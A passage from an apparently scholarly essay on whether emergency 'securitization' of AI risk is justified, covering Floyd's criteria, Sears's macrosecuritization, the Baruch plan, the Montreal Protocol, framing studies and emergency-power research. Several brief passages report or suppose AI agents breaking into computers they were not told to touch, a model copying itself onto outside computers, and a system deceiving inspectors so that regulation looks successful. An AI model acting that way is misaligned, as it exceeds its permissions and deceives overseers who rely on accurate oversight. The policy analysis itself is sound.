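| Conduct | Proportionality | The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat that prompted them |
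| Conduct | Necessity | Officials expect the measures to work, aim for the least overall harm, and do less harm to the thing they are protecting than it would suffer without them |
| Conduct | Discrimination | Those who carry out the measures respect a limited number of relevant human rights |
| Ending | Timing | Just securitization ends once the original threat and any related new ones are gone. Unjust securitization ends at once |
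| Ending | Action | The authorities stop the emergency measures and language immediately, and ideally announce it |
| Ending | Long-term aim | They repair the damage in ways that make a new securitization less likely |

All five criteria for starting emergency measures must be met. During the COVID-19 pandemic, different complaints concerned different criteria. Critics who accused illiberal governments of using the disease to extend their control were denying that those governments had the right intention. Others asked whether lockdowns did too much damage to the economy or to particular groups, which is a question of proportionality. A person could agree with both complaints and still think the virus was an objective existential threat.

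An existential threat in Floyd's sense need not kill anyone. A liberal democracy faces one if people inside the country try to turn it into a dictatorship, even if its territory and population would survive. Her theory could therefore count against plans for AI as well as for them. A project that left one government permanently in control of superintelligence might itself be an objective existential threat, and her criteria could then permit exceptional measures against the planners.

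Floyd's list omits two familiar requirements of just war theory. She moves last resort to her account of duty, and she leaves out legitimate authority because groups other than states can securitize. She thinks right intention and a just referent already guard against people who act mainly for their own benefit. She also does not require the public's consent. A self-appointed private laboratory could therefore in principle meet her criteria, though not Rossiter's.

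A test that requires sincerity but not authority is weak when the actor is an AI company. An executive who wants competitors to slow down may sincerely fear extinction and also expect to make money, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is stronger. A sincere engineer can also be wrong, and could pass the test even if nobody chose them or can dismiss them.

Jessica Wolfendale, a philosopher who took part in Floyd's symposium, objected that the success criterion would condemn slave uprisings in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which had no reasonable chance of success and which people now regard as heroic. Floyd replied that securitization needs only a better chance of success than the less harmful options. A plan to stop superintelligence that was unlikely to work could therefore meet this criterion if the alternatives were even less likely to work. But proportionality would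 count heavily against it, because a small chance of success can justify only a little harm to bystanders.

Proportionality compares total good with total harm, so it can hide who suffers the harm. After the November 2015 attacks in Paris, for instance, the French government's security measures burdened Arabs and Muslims more than other people.

Fiona de Londras, a legal scholar, pointed out that some security measures never look like exceptions. Seventeen days after September 11, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. The changes were meant to be permanent, so they do not fit a theory about temporary exceptions. Floyd conceded this and agreed that such measures need their own ethics. Permanent monitoring of AI chips might also fall outside her criteria, even though a permanent measure arguably needs more justification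 than a temporary one.

Floyd set the bar high because she wants fewer securitizations. She allowed that there might be no real example that meets all her criteria.

### Permission and duty

Securitization that meets the criteria is permissible, but a government may still decline to use it. This permission depends on a forecast that emergency measures would work best. Floyd argues in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* that securitization normally becomes a duty only after people have tried less harmful options at least once and those options have failed.

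If emergency measures are the best way to save people, it may seem that a government permitted to use them is also required to. The philosopher Kieran Oberman makes a similar argument about war. He holds that governments may not force soldiers and taxpayers to bear burdens beyond what they owe to people in dire need. He concludes that no war is optional, because a government must fight a just war that stays within this limit and may not fight one that exceeds it.

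Floyd answers that leaving people some choice about how to meet a threat has moral value, and that a forecast is too uncertain to override that value. In an earlier article, *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize* (2019), Floyd gives the example of a state that expects emergency measures to have a 51 percent chance of success and ordinary politics a 49 percent chance. It would be strange to say that a difference of two percentage points obliges the state to risk killing people and damaging its democracy. Trying the alternatives provides better evidence than a forecast, and may also solve part of the problem.

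The 2019 article compares three ways of understanding last resort. If last resort means that every alternative has run out, no state would ever have a duty to securitize, because someone could always propose another round of talks. Floyd rejects this reading partly because a threat to humanity as a whole, such as a highly contagious disease like the Black Death, might oblige states to use every available means. If last resort means only that officials expect the alternatives to do worse, the difference between permission and duty to securitize disappears. She therefore prefers a version in which states try the plausible alternatives once, though she admits that the delay could lead to deaths.

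Her later chapter illustrates such a trial with an imaginary case in which a developing country has an unprecedented outbreak of dengue fever, which mosquitoes spread. The ordinary response would be to hand out repellent and netting, teach people to cover water containers, and ask them to stay indoors when mosquitoes are most active. An emergency response could include soldiers enforcing curfews, detention of infected people, and vaccines that have not gone through all the usual tests. The government would try the ordinary measures together, since trying them one by one would waste time.

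A trial of alternatives to emergency measures has to last long enough to show whether they fail, without endangering people needlessly. For dengue, infection figures would show this within days or weeks. For climate change, it might take a year or 18 months to tell whether emissions were really falling. Floyd looked for a formula that would set the length of the trial based on how lethal a threat is and where it comes from, and concluded that there isn't one. If a government and most of civil society disagree about whether the time is up, she wants the government to set out its reasons and evidence in public and ask what a reasonable person would conclude.

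An exception applies when people already know that the alternatives cannot work. If ballistic missiles are on their way, a government that can shoot them down must do so, because it is too late to try diplomacy. Floyd also accepts that modelling may sometimes replace a trial, as in vaccine research.

Officials who have a duty to securitize must still follow the rules of conduct, including respect for human rights. Floyd thinks desperation can at most make a wrong more excusable. She says even torture remains wrong in such cases, though people under extreme duress might sometimes have an excuse for it.

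### What counts as evidence of a new danger?

Floyd's examples mostly resemble past events. Superintelligence has never existed, so no one can consult data on it the way they can consult infection figures or records of earlier outbreaks for a disease.

She does not require certainty, since that would let people act only after the event. A threat is objective, in her sense, if the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe in it, even if it later turns out to be unreal. But she expects the evidence to come close to the facts, and she holds people responsible if they act on evidence that does not. The threat must also have a "sufficiently high probability", which her criterion does not quantify.

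A planner would say that AI already meets this standard. A risk of extinction as high as Hinton's estimate would justify drastic action against any other danger. Experts disagree about the risk, but a cautious government has to take catastrophe seriously if competent people who have studied the evidence cannot rule it out. There is also direct evidence from weaker systems, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

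A sceptic would answer that an expert's estimate is not evidence. If two researchers study the same experiments and one puts the risk at 1 percent and the other at 50, most of the difference must come from their assumptions. Rataj, in a thesis on Floyd's theory, argues that judging a threat means judging capabilities and intentions, and that both are very uncertain. With AI, testers can measure what a system can do much better than they can predict what it would do if nobody could stop it. The sceptic can add that if any chance of extinction counted as sufficiently high, the criterion would exclude almost nothing.

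Both have a point, but they are partly discussing different threats. The July attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that AI agents can break into computers nobody told them to touch. It is some evidence that a more capable group could do much greater damage, and only weak evidence that AI will kill everyone. Since Floyd wants measures to address only the threat that prompts them, the attack could support strict controls on agents more easily than a world authority over all advanced computing. A planner who wants powers proportionate to an extinction threat needs evidence of that threat. The planner will reply, correctly, that conclusive evidence would come too late, but evidence can be much better than it is now without being conclusive.

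### Is superintelligence like an incoming missile?

Floyd would permit emergency measures against AI if all five criteria held and the measures seemed more likely to work than ordinary regulation, even if nobody had tried regulation first. Planners need the missile exception only if they claim that governments are morally obliged to act now.

Planners defend securitization with their usual argument against trial and error. They argue that waiting for a licensing law to fail would be like waiting for the first missile to land. Floyd's 2019 article gives them some support, because she concedes that an unknown threat might have no ready-made alternatives to securitization, so scholars might be unable to think of any.

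The sceptic can reply that the missile case is exceptional because the government can see the missiles, knows roughly when they will land, and knows that negotiations would take longer. Failure is much worse when a danger allows no second attempt, but that does not show that licensing or inspections would fail. Floyd waives the requirement to try alternatives first only for people who already have sufficient evidence that those alternatives are unworkable.

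Her examples also suggest that people can often tell that ordinary measures are failing before disaster strikes. She would judge ordinary policing of terrorism by the number of attacks, including foiled ones, and ordinary water-saving by the level in the reservoirs. Governments could similarly judge AI regulation by whether companies hide training runs from inspectors, or whether agents keep escaping the limits their developers set.

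The planner's best answer is that signs of successful regulation might be misleading. A system capable of deceiving its inspectors could make regulation look successful until it failed. A trial might also take longer than the time available. If evaluating a licensing scheme took a year and AI systems could improve themselves beyond human control in six months, the results could come too late.

On present evidence, the sceptic has the stronger argument. The United States has not yet tried licensing the most advanced models, so licensing has not been shown to fail there, and the claim that only months remain is disputed. That could change quickly. If engineers discovered that a model had copied itself onto outside computers and was spreading, the case would look much more like a missile attack, and a government would hardly need to try licensing before shutting those computers down.

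Ian Loader, a criminologist, doubts that anyone would work through Floyd's criteria in an emergency, since the people who declare one insist that there is no time. Floyd replied that there is often more time than they admit. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown becoming law. An AI emergency could leave only hours, so officials would need to do this thinking beforehand, as Scarry recommended.

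### Safety before democracy?

Floyd's criteria can permit some emergency measures without consent. Mittiga (2022) goes further in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, arguing that a grave enough emergency can make authoritarian power legitimate. In his account, a state has foundational legitimacy if it keeps its citizens safe and secures the basic necessities of life. Contingent legitimacy depends on further standards, such as democracy and respect for rights, which matter once those necessities are secure.

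In normal times a state can usually keep people safe while upholding democracy and individual rights. In an emergency these aims may conflict, and Mittiga gives priority to safety. He points out that severe limits on free movement and association became legitimate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Because climate change is an even graver threat to public safety, he argues, legitimacy may require a similarly authoritarian approach. A planner could make the same argument about AI, and it would be stronger if AI threatens everyone's life.

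The pandemic is not enough to support this argument. Many of the governments that restricted movement were elected, and voters could later remove them. They limited some rights temporarily, which is much less drastic than giving up democracy.

A reviewer of *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, Mittiga's later book, doubts that the two kinds of legitimacy can be kept apart. Every society lives with some crime and disorder, and how much is acceptable is a political question for citizens. The same is true of climate change. The objection is even stronger for AI, because people disagree about how large the danger is as well as how much danger to accept. Putting safety first does not settle how safe people need to be or who decides.

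Other critics accept Mittiga's terms but reject the conclusion. ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* raises no particular objection to Mittiga's two kinds of legitimacy but argues that the climate crisis calls for radically renewing and expanding democracy. FEE's *‘Authoritarianism’ May Be Necessary to Fight Climate Change, Cambridge Study Argues* (2022), a libertarian commentary, insists that no genuine threat to humanity requires any infringement of civil liberties. That claim is too strong, since even a short quarantine for a deadly disease infringes someone's liberty.

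Mittiga's argument also depends on authoritarian governments being able to provide the safety that would justify them. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* found that autocracies differ in their efforts on climate change, and that fossil fuel wealth and limits on the ruler's power together shape those efforts. A ruler who faces few checks can act on the danger or ignore it. This does not prove that democracies do better, but it means a planner cannot assume that a government with emergency powers over AI would use them to slow down, especially if it hoped to win a race.

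Mittiga calls his conclusion about authoritarian rule unsettling and takes it as a reason to act early, to prevent a crisis that only authoritarian power could resolve. By the same reasoning, people who fear emergency rule over AI should want ordinary AI laws soon.

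## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Floyd's criteria could permit emergency measures to save a country or to save humanity. Critics of emergency politics disagree about how much that choice matters. Wæver thought that treating an issue as a matter of survival usually does harm, whoever the speaker hopes to save. Other critics think the harm comes mainly from emergency measures taken on behalf of a nation. A government that fears a rival nation may build the very thing that endangers everyone. *Progressive and regressive securitisation*, an article on Covid and Russian aggression, uses "regressive" for securitization that focuses on a threatening Other and on "our" territory, and contrasts it with humanitarianism and cooperation. If the harm comes mainly from this kind, an emergency declared on behalf of humanity would be much safer than one declared on behalf of the United States.

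### Securitization on a larger scale

Buzan and Wæver developed the idea of macrosecuritization, or securitization on a scale above the state, in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). The referent object can be, for example, all of humanity. The Copenhagen School had concentrated on the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. Its members thought most securitization happened there because such groups can easily portray each other as threats, while someone who speaks for the whole world has more trouble finding an audience.

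A referent object larger than the nation does not necessarily unite people. In the Cold War, one side claimed to defend the free world and the other socialism, and they aimed nuclear weapons at each other. Only a referent object that includes everyone leaves no group of people outside it to treat as the enemy.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, proposed in *Existential Security* (2020) that security policy make the survival of humankind its central aim. Sears warned that a national security approach could make threats to humanity worse, and expected states and global institutions to pursue this aim partly through mutual restraint.

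His doctoral dissertation, which he finished shortly before his death in 2023, asked why governments so often fail to act on such threats. He called this macrosecuritization failure. It happens when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue warns that it threatens humanity's survival and says extraordinary action could help, but states do not do enough to reduce the danger. He looked at ten cases:

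- international control of atomic energy
- the spread of nuclear weapons
- biological weapons
- the hole in the ozone layer
- nuclear winter
- global warming
- the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons
- artificial intelligence
- the climate emergency
- the loss of biodiversity

He studied three of them in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

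There is no world government to act for humanity, so Sears thought the great powers decide the outcome. Inside each power, people who say that humanity is in danger compete with people who say that the nation is. If the first group prevails, the great powers may be able to agree on joint action. If the second group does, each power fears the others more than the common danger, and the attempt to protect humanity fails. Sears thought three things influence which group prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each group has at home, and what leaders believe about the threat.

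Campaigners can change what leaders believe, and perhaps who has influence over them, but they can do little about the balance of power. So even if Sears's theory is right, better language might not be enough.

### The failure to control the atomic bomb

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before anyone used it, because he expected an arms race otherwise. The two leaders decided to keep the bomb secret. After Hiroshima his view gained support, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy.

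That March, a group advising the US State Department proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The group's most influential scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb. The group did not trust inspections alone, because a plant that makes fuel for electricity can also make material for bombs. If only the authority could legally run such plants, any plant a government ran for itself would be a clear warning.

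President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (epigraph to Lewis-Jones, 2025, in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). Few attempts to make humanity the referent object are plainer. But Baruch had added conditions to the scientists' proposal. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working.

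The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans remained armed. Five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, starting with a ban and the destruction of every existing bomb within three months. The Americans would then have had to give up their advantage before they could reliably check on the Soviets. On 1 July, during the talks, the United States exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

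Each side proposed a sequence of steps that made sense if it feared the other side more than it feared the bomb, as Sears's theory would predict. But Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, long before Baruch spoke, and he would probably have refused to hand Soviet mines to foreigners however the proposal was worded. An earlier approach of the kind Bohr wanted might have gone better, though nobody can know. Baruch's speech also shows that someone can talk about saving humanity while offering terms that protect a national advantage.

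### The ozone agreement

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European governments were slower to act. A 1985 convention in Vienna committed its members to little more than research and cooperation.

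Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. Negotiations over limits began in December 1986 and took nine months. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and members would restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Governments signed before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic hole. In 1990 they decided to phase out the main CFCs and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040.

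The United States and the Soviet Union were still Cold War rivals when they agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs, so rivalry does not always prevent agreement on a common danger. But CFCs offered neither country a military advantage. Only a few companies made the chemicals in large amounts, and some of them expected to profit from substitutes. Advanced AI is much more like the atomic bomb, because a government may hope to dominate its rivals by getting it first.

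It is also doubtful that ozone was securitized at all. Scientists and campaigners described a danger to life on Earth, but governments responded with an ordinary treaty, and none suspended its normal rules. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none. The treaty required regular scientific reviews and let members tighten the limits as they learned more, which is close to the small, correctable steps that Scott recommended. Corry would call this governing a risk. The case therefore supports cooperating to protect humanity, but gives little support for using emergency powers to do it.

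### Aschenbrenner's choice of words

In a July 2024 essay on an online forum, a critic applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's plan for a government AI project. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity" in *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner used "existential" seven times. Three of these uses described a race with China, and only one clearly referred to the danger AI itself poses to humanity.

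Counts like these are a crude measure. One reader of the critic's essay pointed out that Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly to leave time for safety work. But Aschenbrenner evidently did see a foreign government as the main enemy. The critic's better evidence for this was Aschenbrenner's statement that he worried most about China or another adversary stealing an AI system able to automate AI research.

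The critic's main charge was that Aschenbrenner's forecast could help bring about what it predicted. A government would run something like the Project only if officials believed that national survival depended on it, and Aschenbrenner was trying to persuade them that it did. Once persuaded, they might race even against a competitor who had fallen behind or did not exist, as Americans did over the supposed missile gap. They would also find it hard to slow down later and use their lead for safety, because they would still hold the belief that had justified the Project.

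The critic also thought Aschenbrenner's argument was circular. Aschenbrenner briefly dismissed a pause on AI development as clearly not the way, and he cited competition between nations as a reason against it. But his conclusion that the United States had to compete depended on a pause being impossible.

Three further arguments suggested that cooperation was more feasible than Aschenbrenner allowed:

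- Cost: Aschenbrenner expected AGI to be enormously expensive. If only a frightened government would pay for it, then AGI would come later without the fright, and forgoing it would cost less.
- Deterrence: Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence. A rival who saw it coming might attack first. Both governments would then have reason to forgo it, even if neither believed that AI could escape control.
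- Timing: Nobody has superintelligence yet, so no country would have to give up a weapon that it already holds, as the United States would have had to do in 1946.

The argument from cost is weaker than it was, because private companies have kept financing larger models without a national project. The argument from deterrence is stronger, but it works only if each government can see what the other is building. If the Project looked like an ordinary commercial data center, fear of a secret lead could make both sides hurry. The argument from timing is a good reason to negotiate early.

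The critic expected planners to say there is no time for diplomacy, and replied that governments had formulated and negotiated the Baruch plan in about a year. Those negotiations failed, which makes them an odd precedent for quick success. The Montreal Protocol would have been a better example because it was agreed after nine months of talks, although those talks began twelve years after the first scientific warning.

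### Replies to the critic

The critic had written that national framing is "definitionally" dangerous if it leads to macrosecuritization failure. One reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. The critic admitted the wording was poor and explained that Sears's definition of failure already includes failing to reduce the danger, so the question is whether national framing causes such failures. The critic also conceded that the definition was slippery and that effective action might follow even if macrosecuritization failed. The reader still thought such a definition would only confuse people.

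The reader was right, and the problem limits how much Sears's cases can prove. To test his theory fairly, a researcher would have to decide how leaders had framed each issue without knowing what happened next, and then measure separately whether the danger fell. Even that measurement could be difficult. The attempt to control atomic energy plainly failed, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A defender of national security would credit deterrence, while Lewis-Jones cites scholars who credit luck. Four of the ten cases also concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they provide fewer than ten independent tests.

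The same reader doubted that cooperation was politically possible. He expected Trump to return to power and thought national security officials might be the only people who could persuade Republicans to take AI risk seriously. He asked what alternative there was to Aschenbrenner's approach if the world would neither unite against the danger nor pause. The critic shared his pessimism about Trump but replied that it was no reason to support one of the most dangerous options. The critic argued that Republicans care about things besides national security, and that a national emergency could undermine the ordinary AI governance that already existed.

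Another reader agreed that Aschenbrenner had ignored alternatives, and so had not shown that his conclusion was inevitable, but still thought he was probably right about the best course. That position is consistent, because the critic showed that a national race is dangerous and that Aschenbrenner had not made the case against a pause, but did not show that China and the United States could agree to pause.

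### Who speaks for humanity?

Making humanity the thing to be saved creates a different difficulty because somebody has to speak for it. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) welcome Sears's attempt to bring security theory into the study of existential risk, but they warn that his proposal could give power to whoever claims to speak for humanity. Corry also proposed treating climate change as a risk.

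They point out that powerful people have often decided who counts as human or civilized, and have excluded others as savages. Talk of a single humanity can also hide the fact that some people cause far more of the danger than others, and some suffer far more from it.

Hobson and Corry also worry that emergency measures against risks could spread without end, because a government could always find more conditions that might one day lead to a catastrophe. They cite Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance as the most dramatic example so far.

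Finally, Hobson and Corry doubt that security keeps the same logic when it protects humanity instead of a nation. The modern idea of security developed around sovereign states with enemies, secrets and armies, and applying it to the whole planet may assume a world state without saying so. They fear that in practice existing powers would act as "a global security elite" and present their own interests as those of humanity.

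Who counts as human matters less for extinction than for most dangers, because extinction would include everyone. But those who decide how to prevent it may place the burden on others. If the coalition behind a global halt bombed a data center in a country that had never signed the agreement, that country's citizens might reasonably ask who had authorized the United States and China to act for humanity. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Sears counts as a partial success, raises a similar question. It has probably made the whole world safer, but it recognizes five countries as nuclear powers and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons.

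One way to tell whether a government is invoking humanity to hide its national interests is to look at what it gives up itself. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries made their own cuts first. Baruch asked other countries to accept controls while the United States kept its bombs, at least for a time. A leading AI power that proposed limits in humanity's name would be more believable if those limits applied to its own laboratories from the first day.

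### How American institutions have framed AI

The evidence in this dispute so far comes from one essay and a handful of historical cases. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) provide somewhat broader evidence in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They analyzed 25 texts from US government bodies, technical and scientific groups, and news media, labelling passages with 30 codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

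"Security" was the most common code in their main results, appearing 1,367 times, followed by "risk" at 1,135. "Militarization" appeared 575 times, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. Passages about "regulation" overlapped with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times, which fits Corry's distinction between risks and threats.

Government bodies differed sharply. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defense. Regulation accounted for 20.32 percent of the codes in the order and 3.34 percent in the commission's report, while militarization accounted for 1.60 and 10.67 percent, respectively. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Militarization accounted for 43.7 percent of the codes in a Congressional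 Research Service report on AI and national security.

Most of the scientific and technical texts described humanity as in danger. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classified it as presenting AI as a threat to humanity. They put three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, in a milder category because these warned of catastrophe but asked for ordinary international governance. Aschenbrenner was an exception among the experts because he described China as a threat to the United States and the free world.

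The institution a writer works for seems to influence which danger they emphasize. A defense commission looks for adversaries because that is its job. This should worry anyone who wants to hand AI to the national security agencies and hopes they will treat it as a problem for all of humanity.

The study has serious limits. Twenty-five texts are a small sample, and the researchers chose them partly for the authority of their sources. For press articles, they set out to sample CNN and *The New York Times*, which leaves out most of the American media. Texts about national security naturally mention adversaries, and statements from international meetings naturally use words like "global". The threat language came mostly from Trump's first term and the risk language from Biden's, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this pattern inconclusive. The study also covers only what people said about AI,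 not whether the public accepted the framing or whether it caused any policy.

### When national self-interest helps everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells disagree that national framing is always the problem. They argue that whether a government aims to protect the nation or humanity matters less than how it describes the threat and what it does about it.

If the US government feared that terrorists would use AI to design a biological weapon, it might require AI companies to limit what their models can do in biology, and companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. These measures would be meant to protect Americans, but they would also make the rest of the world safer. Even a measure against China could make other countries safer. If American companies guarded their most advanced models better to keep China from copying them, those models would also be harder for criminals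 and terrorists to steal.

The results are much worse when a government describes the danger as losing a race. It may then militarize AI, spend more to develop it faster, and take less care. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, as Aschenbrenner had. In an extreme case, a country might bomb a rival's data centers because it feared the rival was about to gain a permanent advantage.

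Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer biological weapons as a precedent. States first gave up their programs because they thought this served their national security, and only later negotiated the convention banning them. The United States ended its program partly to keep the weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and everyone else benefited. The precedent is mixed, because national self-interest did not make the Soviet Union comply. It signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly built a huge biological weapons program, which the convention had no inspectors to discover.

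Writing about nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones strongly prefers to treat humanity as the thing to be protected, but thinks this will succeed only if states see protecting humanity as part of their own national security. Lewis-Jones explains that states might not see it that way, even though a nuclear war could destroy them, because nuclear weapons have become part of some governments' identity. Disarmament then feels like losing that identity as well as a weapon. Leaders who come to see AI supremacy as part of what makes their country great could be equally reluctant to give it up.

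This weakens the claim that national framing is harmful in itself. The more dangerous belief is that safety comes from beating a rival. A president who says a runaway AI would kill Americans is framing the threat in national terms, but has the same reason to prevent one as China's leader does.

### Three meanings of "safety"

Governments could agree that AI endangers humanity and still mean different things by making it safe. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025 from the European Union, the United States and China. They recorded which terms appeared together within a sliding 15-word window in each set of texts.

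To find the words most closely tied to "safety", they used a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. They also measured which terms were connected to the most other terms, and which were connected to other well-connected terms.

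| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most connections | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms tied to other well-connected terms | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Words closest to "safety" (NPMI) | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

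Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, the United States treats it as a system that engineers should make perform better, and China treats it as infrastructure that the state must keep from disturbing social order. The three governments therefore regulate different things under the same name, which Guo and Zhang call "structural incommensurability". They think this hinders coordination even when governments sincerely want to coordinate.

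The evidence is much better for Europe than for the United States. A single occurrence of a word is counted in 15 successive windows. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety", so the strongest American association seems to come from a single passage. The same is true of "reliability". By contrast, "health" appears in 975 windows of the European texts, and 715 of those also contain "safety". Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which alone would make the Chinese results look different. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that official texts may not match what regulators do, and that these patterns could change.

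Their conclusion about coordination is too strong. Two governments that use different vocabularies can still want the same chips or fear the same accident. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol had very different economies and legal systems, but they could agree on a list of chemicals to control without sharing a philosophy of safety. An AI agreement could similarly limit the number of chips in a data center or operations in a training run, which Chinese and American inspectors could count in the same way. A promise to keep AI "safe" would be much harder to enforce, since a Chinese official might think a model that criticized the government was unsafe and an American official might not.

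## Whether emergency powers end

When a government declares an emergency, whether to save the nation or to save humanity, some people gain new powers. Critics of emergency politics expect them to keep those powers. The mild form of this is the ratchet effect, in which government power grows during a crisis and does not fully return to its earlier level, as when a wartime tax continues after the war. Entrenchment is much worse, because nobody can then make the people who gained authority give it up.

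A planner who expects human extinction can accept a ratchet, since a somewhat larger government is far better than extinction. Entrenchment is harder to accept, because it could leave a mistaken or malicious government in charge permanently.

### Do states of emergency damage democracy?

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020; final version in *Comparative Politics*, 2021), Lührmann and Rooney ran what they describe as the first statistical test of whether states of emergency are associated with democratic decline. They used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency.

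Lührmann and Rooney explain their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), which describes an earlier version of the work. To measure democratic decline, they used Varieties of Democracy, a project that collects the judgments of more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. The experts' scores showed 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. Lührmann and Rooney then allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

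The 75 percent is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 percent, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline. The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, reported 59 percent for the same number of countries over the same years.

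The main difficulty in measuring the harm emergency powers do to democracy is that governments don't declare emergencies at random. A leader who already means to dismantle democracy has more reason to declare one, so democracy would decline more often under emergencies even if the powers themselves did no damage. An economic collapse could also cause both the emergency and the decline. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil when the economy is in crisis. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth, but they can't measure its leader's intentions.

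Lührmann and Rooney accept part of this. In the 2019 version, they compared a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and can also make the patient worse.

Turkey fits that description. President Erdoğan had been weakening the press and the courts for years before some military officers attempted a coup in 2016. He then declared a state of emergency. Good Authority reports that his government used it to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups. It probably could not have done so much so quickly under ordinary law. When the emergency formally ended in 2018, parliament passed a law keeping several of the powers for another three years.

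In Hungary, democratic decline began before Viktor Orbán's government declared emergencies over migration, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research center in Jerusalem, dates the decline from 2010, when Orbán's party returned to office with enough seats to replace the constitution by ordinary votes. The party did so the next year.

Emergency powers may not be the main way that fear harms a democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, tentatively concludes that terrorism does more harm by helping governments build up their means of repression and by encouraging populist politics hostile to opponents. The true effect of emergency powers is therefore probably smaller than 75 percent, though Turkey shows that they can greatly speed up a decline a leader already wants.

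### Emergency powers and disaster deaths

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, used natural disasters to get around part of the selection problem, because events such as earthquakes do not depend on a president's ambitions. This appears to be the study of disaster deaths that Cremer and Kemp cite. It covers up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, in years when a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand.

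Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and on what the executive gains by declaring one. The first score depends on who declares the emergency, who has to consent and which events justify it. The second depends on whether the executive may dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and take property or censor the press. They compared deaths across countries, allowing for the number of people affected, national income, population, form of government and several other factors.

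Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, and that the power to suspend rights accounted for most of this association. In serious disasters, governments with more of these powers also violated people's physical rights more. They conclude that governments misuse emergency provisions for purposes other than saving lives.

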